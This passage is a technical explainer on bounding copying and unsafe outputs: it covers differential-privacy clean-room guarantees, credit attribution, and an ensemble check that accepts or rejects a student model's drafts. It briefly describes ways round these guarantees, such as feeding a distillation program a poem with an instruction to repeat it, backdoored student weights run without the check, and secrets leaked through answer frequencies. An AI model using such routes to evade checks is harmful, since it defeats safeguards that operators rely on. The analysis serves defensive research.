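With ε = 5, N_D = 200,000 and δ = 0, the factor in front of β is about 29.7 million. A novelist who accepts a copying risk of κ = 10⁻⁹ needs β to be about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a risk of 10% needs about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. The February 2026 text of Cohen's paper gives about 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶ respectively, which don't match its own formula. At β = 10⁻¹⁵ the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁸, thirty times the novelist's limit, and at β = 10⁻⁶ it exceeds 1, so it doesn't limit the risk at all.

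Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The table shows what the theorem then gives with δ = 0.

| N_D | ε | κ at β = 10⁻⁶ | κ at β = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 5.4% | 0.005% |
| 20,000 | 5 | no bound | 0.3% |
| 200,000 | 1 | 54% | 0.05% |
| 200,000 | 5 | no bound | 3% |

The slack δ needs to be chosen as carefully as ε. Steinke recommends a δ of at most one in a million, but at that value N_D · δ alone is 20% for 200,000 works. The novelist would need a δ below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

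Cohen considers the factor N_D far too pessimistic because it treats every work in the dataset as something the user might copy by accident. A realistic picture of a bird, for example, has practically no chance of resembling the Cat in the Hat. Counting only works that share the ideas the user is aiming for could greatly reduce the factor, but this needs further assumptions about ideas and similarity.

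### Why the theorem covers a student

The definition allows the user to be any algorithm, so it can be a distillation program:

1. It sends N prompts to the model and records the answers.
2. It trains a student on this transcript.
3. It gives the student a new prompt and outputs the student's answer.

The user's output is the student's answer, and the theorem bounds the probability that this answer copies. This bound does not contain N, unlike the bound for a student of a near access-free sampler, which has a factor of 2^(Nk). The program may also include a person who questions the student, edits its answers and publishes the result. In Cohen's definition, the user sees only the model's answers, but the proof would also work if the program read the model's exact probabilities or its weights, because differential privacy covers both.

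The theorem also applies when the student itself is produced by private training. A student trained on noisy votes or private predictions is a differentially private function of the original records, so if those records are golden, its users have clean-room protection. For example, suppose each of the 120,000 news items that yield 480,000 private tokens derives from a different copyrighted work. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 3.5, a user with β = 10⁻⁹ has a copying risk of at most 12%, nearly all of it from the term N_D · δ. The same sampler also satisfies differential privacy with δ = 10⁻⁸ and ε = 4.0, which lowers the bound to 0.8%.

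The distillation program must also be blameless, and many programs are not. If a program passes any text it receives to a capable student, someone can give it a poem with an instruction to repeat it, and the student will copy the poem even in the clean room. The theorem therefore needs a program whose prompts are fixed in advance or written by someone careful. It also offers no protection if the student memorised C during its own pretraining, because the student can then recite C whatever its teacher learned. Cohen's definition treats that copying as the user's fault.

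### The limits of private training on golden data

Cohen thinks that a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to pretrain a foundation model is hopeless. The smaller dataset may be enough to fine-tune an existing model. But if that model memorised a novel in pretraining, a user may copy the novel in the clean room as well, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee about that user.

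Making a dataset golden is also much harder than removing duplicates. It requires judging, under vague legal standards, whether two items derive from a common source, which may not be in the dataset. Licences do not remove the problem, since a model might learn a novel's protected expression from two licensed adaptations.

The guarantee applies to each work separately, so a few mistakes do not affect the bound for works that meet the condition. If m items stem from one work, the usual extension of differential privacy to groups replaces e^ε with e^(mε) for that work. With ε = 5 and three items, the factor rises from 148 to about 3.3 million. A golden dataset will stay golden unless a change in the law protects older works retroactively. Expiring copyrights only relax the condition, and no existing item can stem from a work created later.

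Blamelessness is the weakest part of the argument. Nobody can check it in general, not even the user. Cohen admits having no good explanation of why people can avoid the influence of works they know, beyond observing that they usually do. A distillation program is easier to examine than a person, because an engineer can retrain the teacher without C and run the program again. But showing with 95% confidence that β is below 10⁻⁹ for just one work would take about three billion independent runs with no copies.

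Cohen therefore proposes a compensation rule that does not depend on blamelessness. The model's provider pays for an infringement if the copied work occurs too often in the training data, which forensic experts can establish. Under this rule, a company that distils someone else's model would need access to evidence about the teacher's data as well as its own.

### Crediting the works that matter

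*Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related definition for algorithms that may depend heavily on some works if they name them. The algorithm outputs a model and a list of credited training items. Unless an item is credited in every run, the distribution of the output over the runs that don't credit it must be within the (ε, δ) bound, in both directions, of what the algorithm would produce without the item. Ordinary differential privacy is the case in which the list is always empty.

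A support vector machine meets the definition with ε = δ = 0. It separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, and only the points at the edge of the gap determine the boundary. If the algorithm credits those points, removing any uncredited point leaves the boundary unchanged.

Livni and colleagues prove that crediting makes many more classification problems learnable than differential privacy does. Every class of yes-or-no rules learnable from a finite number of examples remains learnable with ε = δ = 0, and the number of credited items grows only logarithmically with the dataset's size. This advantage largely disappears if the choice of credited items must also be private. A class that no private algorithm can learn then requires on the order of 1/α credited items to reach an error rate of α, and not many more would be enough to learn it without any private items.

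By post-processing, a student of such a model inherits the bound for uncredited items, as long as the list of credits stays attached to the student. The student may still depend on the credited items in any way.

### The student proposes and the shard models check

Private training doesn't help with unsafe answers, because removing one training item doesn't turn an unsafe model into a safe one. An operator who keeps the ensemble running can bound both copying and unsafe answers without proving anything about how the student was trained.

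For copying, the method already exists. CP-k, the sampler of Vyas and colleagues that accepts or rejects whole answers, allows any model to propose them. The student can therefore write an answer, and the two shard models compute how likely each of them was to write the same one. If the system accepts a share ν of the student's drafts on a prompt, it is near access-free on that prompt with

k + log₂(1/ν).

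In any one round, the system returns an answer y with probability at most 2^k · q(y) for each shard model q, because it rejects y whenever the student's probability for y is higher than that. Repeating the rounds until one succeeds divides this limit by ν, which gives a bound that holds whatever the student has memorised.

Vyas and colleagues also give a smooth version, which accepts y with probability

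min{1, 2^k · (smallest q(y)) / student(y)}.

Its acceptance rate is at least 1 − d, where d is the sum, over all answers, of any amount by which the student's probability exceeds the smallest shard probability. In both versions, the total variation distance between the checked system and the student is at most 1 − ν. If the system accepts 96% of drafts, it behaves nearly the same as the student alone.

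The check needs a limit on the number of rounds. Suppose the student always answers some prompt with a passage that a shard model would write with probability 2^−400, and k is 20. With the hard threshold, the system rejects every draft and never stops. The smooth version accepts each draft with probability at most 2^−380, but without a limit it would eventually return the passage. If it abstains after five rejected drafts, it returns the passage with probability at most 5 · 2^−380.

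### A consensus check for unsafe answers

No published paper appears to give the corresponding check for a consensus sampler, but a short derivation is possible from the proof of Kalai and colleagues. As before, let g(y) be the average of the s smallest probabilities that the ensemble's models assign to y. Let t(y) be the student's probability of y, and let c be a positive number that the operator chooses. In each round the student proposes an answer y, and the system accepts it with probability

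min{1, c · g(y) / t(y)}.

One round therefore returns y with probability

t(y) · min{1, c · g(y) / t(y)} = min{t(y), c · g(y)} ≤ c · g(y).

If the system abstains after R rejections, it returns y with probability at most cR · g(y). The rest of the proof is the same as for the original sampler, with cR in place of R, and gives

(checked system's risk) ≤ cR · (average risk of the s safest models).

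The checked system is therefore cR-robust. The derivation assumes nothing about the student, which may be unsafe, badly trained or under an attacker's control.

In the earlier example, two safe models choose between A and B, a third always gives the unsafe answer X, and s = 2. The sum of g over all answers, Z, is 0.4, and an exact copy of the sampler would give A and B half the time each. Suppose the student matches the sampler except that it gives X once in 100 answers. The operator sets R = 1 and c = 1/Z = 2.5.

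| Answer | Student's probability | g(y) | Chance of acceptance | Probability of being returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.50 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.49 |
| X | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 4 million | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The student alone gives one unsafe answer in 100. With the check, the risk is 2.5 in a billion, and the system abstains 1% of the time.

The total variation distance between this student and the sampler is 0.01, which by itself allows a risk of 1%. In the checked system, the same distance only determines how often a draft is rejected. With c = 1/Z, one round accepts with probability exactly 1 minus the total variation distance between the student and the sampler's kept answers. Imperfect imitation then makes the system return fewer answers, but it does not weaken the safety bound.

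The operator doesn't have to know Z, because the risk bound holds for every c. Setting c below 1/Z only makes the system reject more drafts. Kalai and colleagues already proposed a rule of this kind, with a random ensemble member as proposer and c = 2^L, to make abstention rarer. In the example above, with a random member as proposer and c = 2.5, the system would accept an answer only 67% of the time, because a third of the member's drafts are X.

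A good student's advantage is clearer when the models overlap less. Suppose Z is 0.1 and the operator accepts a risk factor cR of 10.

| Proposer | c | Maximum rounds | Prompts answered | Average drafts per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ensemble member | 1 | 10 | 65% | 6.5 |
| Student identical to the sampler | 10 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Student at a total variation distance of 0.12 | 10 | 1 | 88% | 1 |

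Even a perfect student cannot avoid the trade-off between risk and abstention that Kalai and colleagues proved. One round accepts a draft with probability at most cZ. On a prompt where Z is one in a million, a system with c = 10 therefore rejects at least 99.999% of drafts, however good they are. These rejections are useful because a student alone would answer such a prompt even though the ensemble's models disagree about it.

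The check does not remove unwanted traits that show only in the frequency of harmless answers. Suppose the safe models end half of their number sequences with an even number, the third model does so 55% of the time, and the student has learned to do so 90% of the time. With c = 2, the system accepts all the student's sequences, because none is more than twice as likely under the student as under the ensemble's models. For a fixed prompt, the leakage bound of Kalai and colleagues still applies with cR in place of R. With a factor of 10, an answer can reveal at most 3.5 bits about a secret beyond what the safe models reveal, even if the student has learned the secret. As with the original sampler, these bits add up over many answers.

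The reported probabilities must also be the ones the student samples from. Many systems sample at a low temperature to make a model's output less random, which changes these probabilities. If the student gives an answer with probability 0.9 but the reported probability is 0.3, the system may return that answer three times as often as the bound allows.

### The cost of keeping the ensemble

A language model needs 500 sequential steps to write a 500-token answer, but it can check an existing answer in one pass by computing the probabilities of all its tokens. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) explains that speculative decoding relies on this difference in speed.

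The original consensus sampler already benefits from this, because in each round one member writes a draft and the others only compute probabilities. A student reduces computation further if it is smaller than the members or if the system accepts its drafts more often. With three ensemble members and the figures in the table above, the random proposer needs 6.5 drafts and about 20 probability calculations per prompt, while the student needs one draft and four calculations, including its own. However, the system must check the whole answer before showing any of it, so users have to wait.

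If a sampler combines its models token by token, a student can speed it up by drafting several tokens for the ensemble to check. The ensemble accepts each token with probability min{1, p/t}, where p is the ensemble's probability for the token and t is the student's. After a rejection, the system draws a replacement from the tokens for which p exceeds t, with probability proportional to p − t. The output has exactly the ensemble's distribution, so every guarantee about the ensemble's answers still holds. The same correction does not work for a consensus sampler of whole answers, because the operator would need to know Z.

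Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Speculative Ensemble*, where the ensemble's own members take turns proposing and checking tokens. Their method ran 1.11 to 2.23 times as fast as an ordinary ensemble, and they prove that it is never slower. A student trained to imitate the ensemble might do better. According to *SpecDiff-2* (2025), training the drafting model to match the checking model more closely has become a popular way to get more tokens accepted.

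The acceptance rule has to be the exact one. Sharma notes that some widely used software also accepts tokens whose probability is close to that of the large model's most likely token. Suppose the most likely token has probability 0.4, another has 0.3, and the rule accepts anything above half of the highest probability. If a student always proposes the second token, the rule always accepts it, so that token is 3.3 times as likely as under the ensemble. A sequence of 20 such tokens is nearly 30 billion times as likely.

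Every member of the ensemble must keep running for as long as the student is in use. If copying is the only concern, one small safe model may be enough. Anchored Decoding needs no further training and works with any model whose next-token probabilities are available, so a student could serve as the capable model. He et al. also provide a byte-level version for pairs of models with different tokenizers. As in its original use, only the worst-case version of Anchored Decoding gives a ratio bound.

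This kind of check is unsuitable for a student meant to protect privacy. The owner would have to add noise to whatever the members reveal and count the disclosure towards ε, as with on-policy distillation. The owner would also have to keep the original models.

The guarantee covers only the checked system. The student's weights may still contain a memorised book or a backdoor, and anyone who obtains them can run the student without the check. An operator who publishes the weights therefore loses the guarantee, while a differentially private student keeps its guarantee after publication. Distilling the checked system into a second student would not help, because the second student would again learn from a transcript in which only the individual answers have a useful bound.
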